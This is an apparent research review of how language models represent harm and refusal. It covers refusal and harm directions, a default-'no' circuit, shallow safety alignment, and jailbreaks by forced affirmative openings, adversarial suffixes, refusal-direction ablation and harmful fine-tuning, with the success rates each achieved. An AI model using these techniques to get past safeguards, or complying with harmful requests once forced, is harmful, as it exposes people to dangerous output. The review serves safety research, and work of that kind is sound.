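Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request changes the answer to "Certainly", but the same direction makes models refuse ordinary requests. It promotes whichever word fits a harmful request in the given task, as a representation of harm should, so it can't simply be promoting refusing words or accepting ones.

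The refusal direction leaves the cake answer at "No", but a vector with no effect would do the same. The bomb request is more informative, because a vector that made requests seem more harmful should have strengthened "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No" instead. This suggests that the direction makes refusing words more likely, even when the refusing word denies that there is any harm. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the direction makes the bomb seem harmless, which would be hard to reconcile with its causing refusals of harmless requests elsewhere.

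This is a cleaner test than comparing groups or angles because the judgement and the wording favour opposite answers, and because the researchers intervene on the model instead of only reading from it. One weakness is that the models Braun tested already tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, so a model whose activations have been disturbed might default to that answer. Steering with random vectors of the same size would measure that effect. The harmfulness result on the cake request is less likely to have this problem, because there the answer moved away from "No".

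A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that a model answering "No" has answered the question, whereas a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. Zhao replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes the vector's function, which is to bring out words that convey refusal in a given context. Without the explicit options "Certainly" and "No", Zhao said, the outputs can be mixed. The model may ignore the question and decline to answer, but in some test cases it still gives something like "No".

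This reply makes it unlikely that the direction promotes only a few fixed tokens. When the prompt leaves the form of the answer open, the same steering can produce a full refusal. Zhao acknowledged that it is still unclear whether models represent declining as anything beyond the words used to express it. Either way, the direction affects the kind of reply and leaves the model's judgment of whether the request is harmful mostly unchanged. An affirmative opening could therefore prevent a refusal without making the request seem any less harmful to the model.

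### Do models refuse harm or alarming words?

If refusal depended on wording and had little connection to harm, alarming words alone might trigger it. Kwon tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with 120 requests in each of four groups: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without alarming words. Kwon fixed the keyword list and labels before looking at any results. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, only some of which contain alarming words. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and from the safe half of XSTest, which contains questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

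| Requests | Source | Refusal rate | Average score on a harm probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | AdvBench | 1.00 | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | AdvBench | 1.00 | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming words | XSTest | 0.59 | 0.225 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | Alpaca | 0.08 | 0.035 |

The model refused every harmful request, whether or not it contained alarming words. Among harmless requests, the words seemed to matter a lot. Refusal rates differed by 51 points between XSTest requests, which contain such words, and Alpaca requests. That gap is an upper limit on the words' effect, because the two datasets also differ in style.

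Because the model refused every harmful request, the experiment could not have shown whether alarming words make such refusals more likely. Kwon therefore repeated it with SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. That model refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests with them. In a statistical model of these refusals, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming words by about 1.7. Kwon describes the 7-point difference between the two sets of harmful requests as real but small, but if this run also had 120 requests of each type, the difference could easily be chance.

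The probe scores should be read more cautiously than the refusal rates. Kwon trained the probe on AdvBench and Alpaca, and Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, because every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and hardly any Alpaca prompt does. A probe that had partly learned to detect the full stop would give both AdvBench cells the same high score. Kwon's probe must have learned more than that, since it also separated unsafe from safe XSTest questions with an AUROC of 0.79. But its average score on the unsafe questions was only 0.49, about half its usual score on AdvBench.

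Kwon had earlier concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because on XSTest alone, the direction separating unsafe from safe requests and the direction separating refused from answered ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in deep layers. Kwon withdrew this claim after the later experiment showed that the supposed refusal direction partly encoded alarming words, which lowered its similarity to the harm direction. It encoded them because the mismatches between harm and refusal in XSTest are mostly harmless questions with such words that models refuse.

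Kwon's second search kept harm constant by using only harmful requests. After a weaker forced opening, the model refused 41 of them and complied with 29. The average difference between the two groups gave a direction almost at right angles to the harm direction (cosine similarity 0.06), but it predicted refusal only slightly better than the harm direction did (AUROC 0.65 against 0.64). A probe trained on the whole activation reached about 0.85. The activation therefore held more information about the coming decision than the harm direction captured, but that information was spread over several directions. These figures are rough because they come from only 70 requests.

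### Refusal as a separate, later step

Kwon's results concern the properties of a request that lead to refusal, whereas the reply inversion task concerns what the refusal signal changes once it is present. Extending the earlier toy calculation shows how both can be right. Let the refusal signal be

s = a·h + b·w,

where h is the model's reading of harm, w is the amount of alarming vocabulary, and a and b set how much each contributes. Kwon's experiments suggest that a·h is usually much larger than b·w. Steering along the harmfulness direction raises h and, through it, s, so the model both judges the request harmful and refuses it. Steering along the refusal direction raises s and leaves h where it was, so the model refuses without changing its verdict. That is the pattern Zhao and colleagues found.

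Kwon's data also include refusals without a high harm score. The model refused 59% of the alarming but harmless questions, but the probe scored only 12% of XSTest's safe questions above 0.5. Kwon concludes that refusal is "primarily driven by the harm representation but severable from it". The withdrawn claim is also compatible with the reply inversion task, because Kwon withdrew an inference from a low cosine similarity and the task doesn't rely on such an inference. Since that inference was withdrawn, the cosine similarity of 0.1 in Llama 2 should carry little weight.

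So when a harm probe still gives a high score under a forced opening, h is high, but s may have fallen.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the two steps inside the network. They compared 18 base models with their chat versions, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. To measure refusal they converted the residual stream at intermediate points into logits z and computed

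R = log Σ exp(z of refusing words) − log Σ exp(z of complying words).

When a layer adds its attention or MLP output, the change in R shows how far that output moves the model towards a refusing word. For each output, the researchers subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones.

Whether a request was harmful could already be read from the base models' activations, most clearly from attention outputs in early layers, and chat training did not systematically make it easier to read. In all 18 pairs, the MLPs contributed more to refusing words on harmful requests after chat training. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions before chat training and 64% after it. This is consistent with the late refusal neurons that Herring and colleagues found. Siu and colleagues found larger contributions from attention,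 but they measured contributions to the refusal direction in earlier layers rather than to the words themselves. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model at different stages of training, also suggests that the link between harmfulness representations and behaviour strengthens late in training. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining steered the chat model modestly, and those from later training stages steered it much more effectively.

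Weng and colleagues tested whether the attention outputs influence refusal through the later MLPs by copying attention outputs from harmful requests into runs on matched harmless ones. In Gemma4-12B, this raised refusals of the harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100. When the researchers also reset selected later MLP outputs to their original values, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding numbers were 11, 39 and 14.

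Resetting the selected MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the change in R across three models, while resetting attention outputs in the same layers removed at most 19% and sometimes increased the change. Which MLPs were reset mattered less, since resetting a random set of later ones removed 30% to 84%. The pattern did not hold in Qwen3.5-9B, where resetting the selected MLPs removed only 11% to 19% of the change and the number of refusals barely changed at any stage.

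In six Qwen models that reason before answering, judging harm and refusing also happened at different times. The harm judgment was readable throughout the chain of thought, but the MLPs contributed little to refusal words at the points the researchers sampled there. Their contribution jumped when the model chose the first word of its visible answer.

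## Do language models have a general tendency to say yes?

Perhaps an affirmative opening defeats refusal because chat models generally favour "yes" over "no", and refusal has to overcome this bias. If so, the bias should also appear on yes-or-no questions where there is nothing to refuse. Researchers have found biases on such questions, but not always towards "yes".

### Yes and no when there is nothing to refuse

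Braun tested language models for acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The evidence that models instead favour "no", even when "no" expresses agreement, depends on a doubtful comparison. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second of two neutral labels, such as "Void" rather than "Valid". But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which corresponds to the first label. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first label for 2,915 of 3,394 English questions, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the disagreement version about that often, but Llama did so 1,390 times.

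Combining answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" gives a fairer test, because a model with a stable view says "yes" to exactly one of them, so half of its answers should be "yes". In Braun's English data, "yes" made up 60% to 65% of the answers in four models and 49% in GPT-4o. The share ranged from 43% to 67% in German and from 53% to 81% in Polish. The models leaned towards "yes" more often than "no", but this is weak evidence of a general tendency because Braun tried only one wording of each question and models may misread the double negative.

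Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) give better evidence for a preference for "no" in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models the same questions in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other a choice between two options with the same meanings. The models leaned further towards the negative answer when they had to express it as "no". The effect was strongest when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Supplying the missing context or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced it, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. These models seem to answer "no" partly because they are uncertain.

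Logic questions produced a different result. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, generated 24,000 questions of the following kind: Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and Jane isn't watching a show, so can we infer that John is reading a book? The inference was valid in half of them. For ten open models, the researchers measured

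P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

which ignores all other possible replies. The models leaned towards "yes" on plain statements and slightly less so on statements about what is possible. On statements about what is certain, they leaned towards "no". The same models can therefore lean either way depending on a word like "may" or "must". However, Wang and Shi did not ask each question in a reversed form, so they cannot separate a preference for a word from a mistake about the logic.

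Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, did reverse their questions. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They asked, for example, both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Let q₁ be the share of answers that judge the act wrong when the question says "wrong", and q₂ the share when it says "right". Then

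judgment s = (q₁ + q₂)/2 and bias b = (q₁ − q₂)/2.

Suppose a model answers "yes, wrong" to 59% of the first questions and "no, not right" to 81% of the second. Its judgment score is 0.70 and its bias is −0.11, where a negative value means a preference for "no". The average bias on plain questions was also −0.11. The bias was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language, and model averages ranged from −0.05 to −0.19.

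The bias toward "no" may come partly from what the questions mean. An ordinary act can be neither wrong nor especially right, so "no" can be a reasonable answer to both questions. Consistent with this, the bias was larger for acceptable acts than for violations. The same models also showed a tendency closer to acquiescence. When they answered with a letter that stood for a full statement, they preferred the statement containing the word used in the question. This preference averaged +0.08 and was positive in all 48 combinations.

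Answers to negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", are harder to interpret. If "yes" counts as "it was wrong", the bias changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations. But the first word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. In English, "yes" after "Don't you think …?" nearly always meant that the act was wrong (or right, if the question asked that), but after "Do you not agree …?" it usually meant "I do not agree". The judgments in the full sentences barely changed. The sign changes therefore mostly reflect what "yes" means after a negative question, and they are poor evidence that the models became more or less willing to agree.

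### A circuit for a default "no"

An early explanation, from *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024), links the preference for "no" to attention heads that give more weight to "No" in the prompt than to "Yes". This explanation applies only when the prompt contains both words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a default "no" that does not depend on the prompt containing them, mainly in Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer open model from Google.

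The experiment uses a test from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations. They make the vector by recording the activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. They tell the model that they inject a thought in half of the trials and ask whether it detects one. With 500 concepts injected at layer 37, Gemma reported an injection in a little under 40% of the trials that had one. It reported none in the trials without one, so its default answer is "no".

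The researchers then looked for whatever produces this default. They used transcoders, separate networks that approximate an MLP as a set of learned features, and scored each feature just before the reply began:

score = (w · (u_Yes − u_No)) × activation,

where w is the direction the feature writes to and u_Yes and u_No are the directions that raise the logits of the two words. They selected the 200 features that most favoured "No" and called them gates. A typical gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

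When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper calls this ablation, but it restores the "no" signal. Copying the gates' lower values into a run without an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of trials. The same interventions on the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect. In this task the model says "yes" because a "no" signal has weakened, and there is no sign of a separate tendency towards "yes".

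Evidence carriers are the features that weaken the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each responds more strongly the further the activations move in one particular direction. Some correspond to a subject, such as geology for the concept of granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of topic. Resetting all the carriers of the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity at the strength the researchers used. Resetting only the top-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, so the model apparently combines many weak signals.

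The default also restricts the model's reports more than its ability to make them. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the model went on to name the right concept 57.7% of the time, and still did so 46.2% of the time with the gates reset.

An injection might make the model say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this in Claude Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the injections produced no more "yes" answers. Results for other models were less clear. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found shifts toward "yes" of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong. The largest shift on questions about injection was 39.1 points. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*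 (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the question of whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The model never said "yes" without an injection, but with one, it did in 12% to 16% of trials at the most sensitive layer. An injection can therefore weaken the default "no" on some other questions, but this explains only part of the model's detection of injections.

The default also comes from chat training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, and its main gate responded much more weakly to injections. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, false reports fell to nearly zero only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. In a smaller version of this training, detection exceeded false reports by 14.4 points with all the data, 11.5 points without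 the safety data and 3.8 points with only the safety data. A model can therefore learn to say "no" by default without learning to refuse harmful requests in the same training stage.

### How refusal can influence a separate default

Two findings suggest that this circuit is distinct from the refusal direction. The first is that the concept vectors' main axis of variation is almost the same as the direction that separates detected from undetected concepts (cosine similarity 0.97), but nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (−0.09). Pointing away from refusal is therefore not what makes a concept detectable. This is only weak evidence about the gates themselves, because the axis describes what the researchers injected, not what the gates write. The direction that separates detected from undetected concepts also accounts for only part of detection. When the researchers replaced a detectable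 concept's component along that direction with one from an undetected concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, but replacing everything except that component lowered it almost as far, to 44.4%.

The second, more direct finding is that the main gate still responded to injections in the same way after the researchers removed the refusal direction. But removing it changed the model's answers a great deal. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

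These findings are compatible if the gates and refusal contribute separately to the same answer. As an illustration with invented numbers, let a be the pull towards "yes", G the gates' signal, and D a further push towards denial that depends on the refusal direction. The model says "yes" when

y = a − G − D

is above zero. Let a = 3, and suppose that an injection lowers G from 5 to 2.

| Trial | Refusal direction | G | D | y | Answer |
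|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Intact | 5 | 2 | −4 | No |
| Injection | Intact | 2 | 2 | −1 | No |
| No injection | Removed | 5 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Injection | Removed | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Removing D leaves the gates unchanged, but it lets a weakened "no" turn into a "yes". Most trials without an injection stay below zero, though random variation would push a few above it, as in Gemma. On this account, the model becomes more likely to report an injection without getting better at detecting one. The real change may be more complicated, because some evidence carriers were less closely related to detection after the removal, and the researchers suggest that other channels may have opened.

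The tendency to deny probably comes from training models to say that they have no thoughts or feelings. The researchers tested this by training five chat models to prefer replies that affirm internal states, or something that functions like them, over replies that deny them. This raised detection in most models and kept false reports near zero. Training them to sound tentative had no such effect. The link to harm is plausible because Joad and colleagues found that safety refusals share a component with refusals of questions that treat the model as a person. A direction computed from harmful requests could therefore include some of the signal for denying thoughts.

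Removing the refusal direction improved detection in four more models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, while removing a random direction of the same size usually didn't. Each model's largest improvement, measured as detection minus false reports, ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma3-27B. Each setting had only ten trials without an injection, so the estimates of false reports are rough.

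Removing the refusal direction can also shift choices that involve neither refusal nor introspection. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models predict whether stocks would rise or fall, a task the original models never refused. Published versions without the refusal direction predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 points in a Gemma 4 model and 7.4 points in a Qwen3 model. Fafuła did not test a model with a random direction removed, so other edits to the weights might have a similar effect. Even so, a change in "yes" answers after refusal ablation doesn't show that refusal produced the original "no".

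### From introspection to harmful requests

The gates are evidence about one unusual question, and the researchers caution that the mechanism may not extend to other kinds of introspection. Answering "no" to that question is also different from refusing to answer it. Saying "no" and refusing may overlap, since adding the refusal direction in the reply inversion task made models answer "No". But the researchers measured the gates at the last prompt position, where they influence the first word of the reply. A forced opening replaces that word, so it could make a model comply without weakening any gate.

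Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used forced openings to make ten open models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, then asked each model whether it had meant what it said. They compared the results with the models' answers about their own unforced replies to the same requests. The gap was largest for Qwen3-14B, which said it had meant 12.7% of its forced replies, 74 percentage points less than for its unforced ones. Models that disowned replies mostly cited safety or policy, or said they had not intended them.

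In all six models tested, removing the refusal direction brought close to zero the gap between how often the models said they had meant their unforced replies and how often they said so about forced ones. In four models, this was mainly because they more often said "yes", they had meant the forced reply. These extra "yes" answers made their reports less accurate, whereas more "yes" answers had made Gemma's reports of injected concepts more accurate. In the other two models, the gap closed mainly because they claimed fewer of their unforced replies, so a general shift towards "yes" cannot explain all the results. Removing random directions also closed part of the gap in four models, and in Qwen3-14B it closed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did.

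The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the Qwen3 models almost always said "no", whether or not the opening had been forced. But the larger models had clearly distinguished the two kinds of reply when asked about their intentions. A default "no" can therefore hide a distinction that a model reports when asked differently.

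## Why do the first words of a reply decide so much?

Chat models have no consistent preference for "yes", so the effect of an affirmative opening needs a more specific explanation. One possibility is that models learn to continue a reply the way it began, while safety training mostly changes how it begins.

*Jailbroken* proposed the first half of this explanation in 2023, in its account of competing objectives. Developers train chat models to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these objectives can conflict. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely follows an agreeing first sentence, so once a reply has begun with agreement, the objective of predicting text works against refusing.

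GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of 32 harmful requests (22%) when instructed to begin its reply in an agreeing way, two (6%) when instructed to begin with "Hello!", and one (3%) with no such instruction. Claude v1.3 refused all 32 in every condition. "Hello!" may have had little effect because a refusal can easily follow it. A refusal is much less natural after "Here's a fun fact:", the opening that removed most refusals in Kwon's experiment.

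*Jailbroken* also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. GPT-4's training built on that of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The objective rewarded replies that people preferred, but it also penalised moving far from the base model and predicting pretraining text badly. The conflict was therefore part of the objective, and the paper suggested introducing human values during pretraining instead. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports an attempt at this that added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Measured before any chat training, the rate of harmful completions fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant of the method.

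### What three words of agreement do to the odds

A model can refuse almost all harmful requests and still rarely refuse once its reply has opened with agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned to imitate 10,000 replies to harmful requests. Of these, 9,800 open with a refusal and 200 open with three words of agreement. Only one of the 200 then turns into a refusal.

Before the first word, the model gives refusal a probability of 98%. After the three words of agreement, the probability is 0.5%, because only one of the 200 replies that began this way was a refusal. Forcing the model to open with these words puts its reply in this rare group.

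The same numbers show why safety training might never change what happens there. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(agreeing opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

If the model opened with agreement 90% of the time before safety training, and 99.5% of those openings led to harmful replies, it gave harmful replies in 0.90 × 0.995, or about 90%, of cases. Lowering only the rate of agreement to 2% brings harmful replies down to about 2%. The model now looks safe in ordinary tests, but when it does open with agreement, it still gives a harmful reply 99.5% of the time.

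### How Qi and colleagues measured shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, presented evidence that real chat models follow this pattern, which they called shallow safety alignment. To measure how much safety training had changed the output probabilities at token k, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chat model and its base model:

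D_k = Σ_v π_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log [π_chat(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)].

Here x is the request, y_<k is the reply before token k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. In the invented example, if we count only "refuse" and "agree" as options, the divergence is about 2.2 at the opening, where one model gives refusal a 98% probability and the other gives it 10%, and zero afterwards.

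Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark and paired each with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. In these answers, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Part of this decline is probably not specific to safety. They cite earlier work that found a similar decline outside safety-related contexts, and any two competent models will tend to agree more once a sentence is under way.

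Their next experiment forced base models to begin with a refusal. The table shows the percentage of replies that a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harmfulness score.

| Model | No forced opening | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4 | 14.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

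Base models evidently learn from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve most of its visible effect by getting the model to start one. The chat models relied on a few stock openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The researchers also tested the reverse, by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful output rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. About three quarters of the increase came from the first five tokens. The rate levelled off below 60%, so the chat model kept some resistance deep into the reply, although these figures don't count answers that were only partly harmful.

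Measurements on later models show a similar pattern. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence in Llama-3.1-8B of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. A forced opening of four tokens led to harmful output in 47.5% of cases. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that forced openings could produce harmful output in all 50 open-weight models they tested. Larger models were generally no more robust, though some reasoning models resisted better.

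Bach and colleagues also changed how the chat model chose each token, by lowering the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more, in proportion to the difference. Harmful output fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while scores on most standard benchmarks moved by less than two points. The penalty enlarges existing differences between the two models. So after the forced opening, the chat model probably still favoured safer tokens more than the base model did, but not by enough to change the reply without the penalty.

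### Why fine-tuning erodes the first words fastest

Further training, or fine-tuning, can undo refusal within a few weight updates. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful output was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The training loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training answer. An update pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. In the invented example, the safety-trained model gives an agreeing opening a probability of 0.02 and the harmful continuation 0.995, so the push is 0.98 on the opening and only 0.005 on the continuation. In the real measurements, too, losses and gradients were much larger at the first few tokens, and the probabilities there moved furthest from those of the original chat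 model.

Harmless training data can have a similar effect. Chat models tend to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many datasets contain answers that start directly with the content. This mismatch again produces large updates at the first tokens. After ten updates on a dataset of database queries, the rate of harmful output was 13.6%, and after more than 600 it was 14.9%. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, the rates were 22.1% and 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early updates also disturb the probabilities of refusal openings.

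Researchers tested the importance of the first tokens by penalising changes to the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning, most strongly for the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The rate was 86.2% when the penalty was equally weak at every position, so the protection depended on the stronger penalty at the start. It also depended on beginning training with small updates; the rate was 29.1% without them.

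### Why training produces this pattern

Qi and colleagues point to what models see during safety training. People who write example replies have little reason to write one that starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the model is scored on replies it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one. Their proposed remedy is based on adding examples of replies that start harmfully and then refuse. Preference data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred replies is often concentrated in their early tokens.

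Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical version of this argument. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply once the first t tokens are known. The amount that token t reveals about harm is

I_t = E[(h_t − h_{t−1})²].

Young proves that the training signal for reducing harm at position t is at most a constant times √I_t. If the first k tokens settle whether the reply is harmful, both I_t and the training signal are zero at every later position.

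In the invented example, the opening is one step and the decision whether to turn back is the next. Before safety training, when the model agrees 90% of the time, I is 0.089 for the opening and 0.0045 for turning back. When the model agrees only 2% of the time, the values are 0.019 and 0.0001. Learning to refuse at the opening therefore removes most of the already small signal for learning to refuse later.

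Training the opening of a reply can also change later probabilities as a side effect, because all positions share the same weights. Young shows that once the reply's harmfulness is determined, these changes are unrelated to it. So a large KL divergence late in a reply would not prove that the model can recover. Measuring how likely the model is to start refusing after a harmful opening would test this directly.

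Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation, based on predictability. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on those later tokens changes little. Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, the gradient on the token's logit is still half its maximum size. Predictability can therefore explain why training on later tokens changes the model less, but on these averages it doesn't explain why training on them would change almost nothing.

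Lyu and colleagues also found that models can abandon a refusal that is well under way if harmful text interrupts it. So the beginning of a reply may matter only because it is the text the model is continuing, and later text can redirect the model in the same way.

Bach and colleagues emphasize position itself more. Early tokens influence every later prediction, and they argue that the training signal weakens over longer contexts. This explanation is hard to separate from the others because the decision whether to comply usually comes first. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment and an explicit decision before answering. Training then mostly affected that passage, as Young's theory would predict, but the passage also came first, so its position could also explain the result. Even before this training, forcing the decision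 to be "refuse" made the reply safe in every case.

A fixed refusal phrase may not be essential to safety training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training reply into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is a problem. The stock phrases encouraged models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced refusals of harmless requests and kept safety at a comparable level.

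### Shallow outputs do not imply a shallow representation of harm

Shallow alignment describes a model's output probabilities at different token positions, not how well the model represents harm internally. Young's theory explicitly excludes internal representations, and Qi and colleagues note that safety may have more than one kind of depth.

A low KL divergence late in a reply shows that the chat model's outputs resemble the base model's. The chat model could still represent the request as harmful, even if its probabilities were identical to the base model's, because base models represent harm too. Weng and colleagues could read harm from base models' activations, and Arditi and colleagues found that these activations align with the refusal direction much more on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

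Fine-tuning can test whether a model still represents harmfulness internally when it refuses less often. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted harm probes to eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

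At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version (AUROC of at least 0.9987), even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The distance between the two groups shrank at the last template token, where the model computes the first word of its reply. The versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, and the others kept 87%. Versions whose compliance had risen more kept less separation (rank correlation −0.87). The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at this token (AUROC of at least 0.981).

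Some of the loss at the last template token was unrelated to harm. A probe for the length of the request also lost separation there, keeping 58% in the versions with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. The near-perfect scores at the end of the request also call for some caution, because the harmful prompts came partly from AdvBench and the harmless ones partly from Alpaca, and Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation can distinguish these two sets. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between the two positions on requests from other sources, although the probes were weaker on those requests to begin with.

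*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar result after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Probes in the late layers of three coding models kept an AUROC above 0.97, even though the models complied with most harmful requests. The probes were refitted after fine-tuning, so they show that information about harm was still present, but not that it had kept its original form.

All these probes read the model's activations at prompt positions, which a forced opening cannot change. They therefore can't show whether the refusal signal is weak, outweighed or unused at the response positions.

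## Does an affirmative opening lower the refusal signal?

If an affirmative opening suppresses refusal, the refusal signal should be weaker after the opening than it would be without it. Researchers have measured such drops in two situations. Some attacks change the prompt, which can lower the signal at the last prompt position, before the model generates any text. A forced opening can lower the signal only at the response positions.

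### Attacks that change the prompt

The clearest case of suppression involves an adversarial suffix, a string that a search algorithm builds to be added after a harmful request and stop the model from refusing. According to *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the search aims for a reply that starts with "Sure". A suffix can therefore produce the same first words as a forced opening, but with a suffix the model generates those words itself.

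Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last prompt position, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random strings. With the suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, so the fall depended on what the suffix contained and not just on the added length.

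To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend mainly to the request, but with the suffix in place they attended mainly to the suffix, so they would have carried less information about the harmful request to the last position. Their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

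This is good evidence of suppression, but only for one suffix in one small model. The researchers generated 100 suffixes and chose one that worked on a wide range of requests. They contrast their result with earlier work, in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right, since a suffix could lower the refusal signal without changing the model's judgment of harm. The signal fell before the reply began, so the experiment shows that a weak refusal signal can precede an affirmative opening, not that the opening weakens the signal.

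Other attacks affect the model's internal signals differently. Chua and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and measured them along both the harmfulness and refusal directions. The readings below come from layer 27, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

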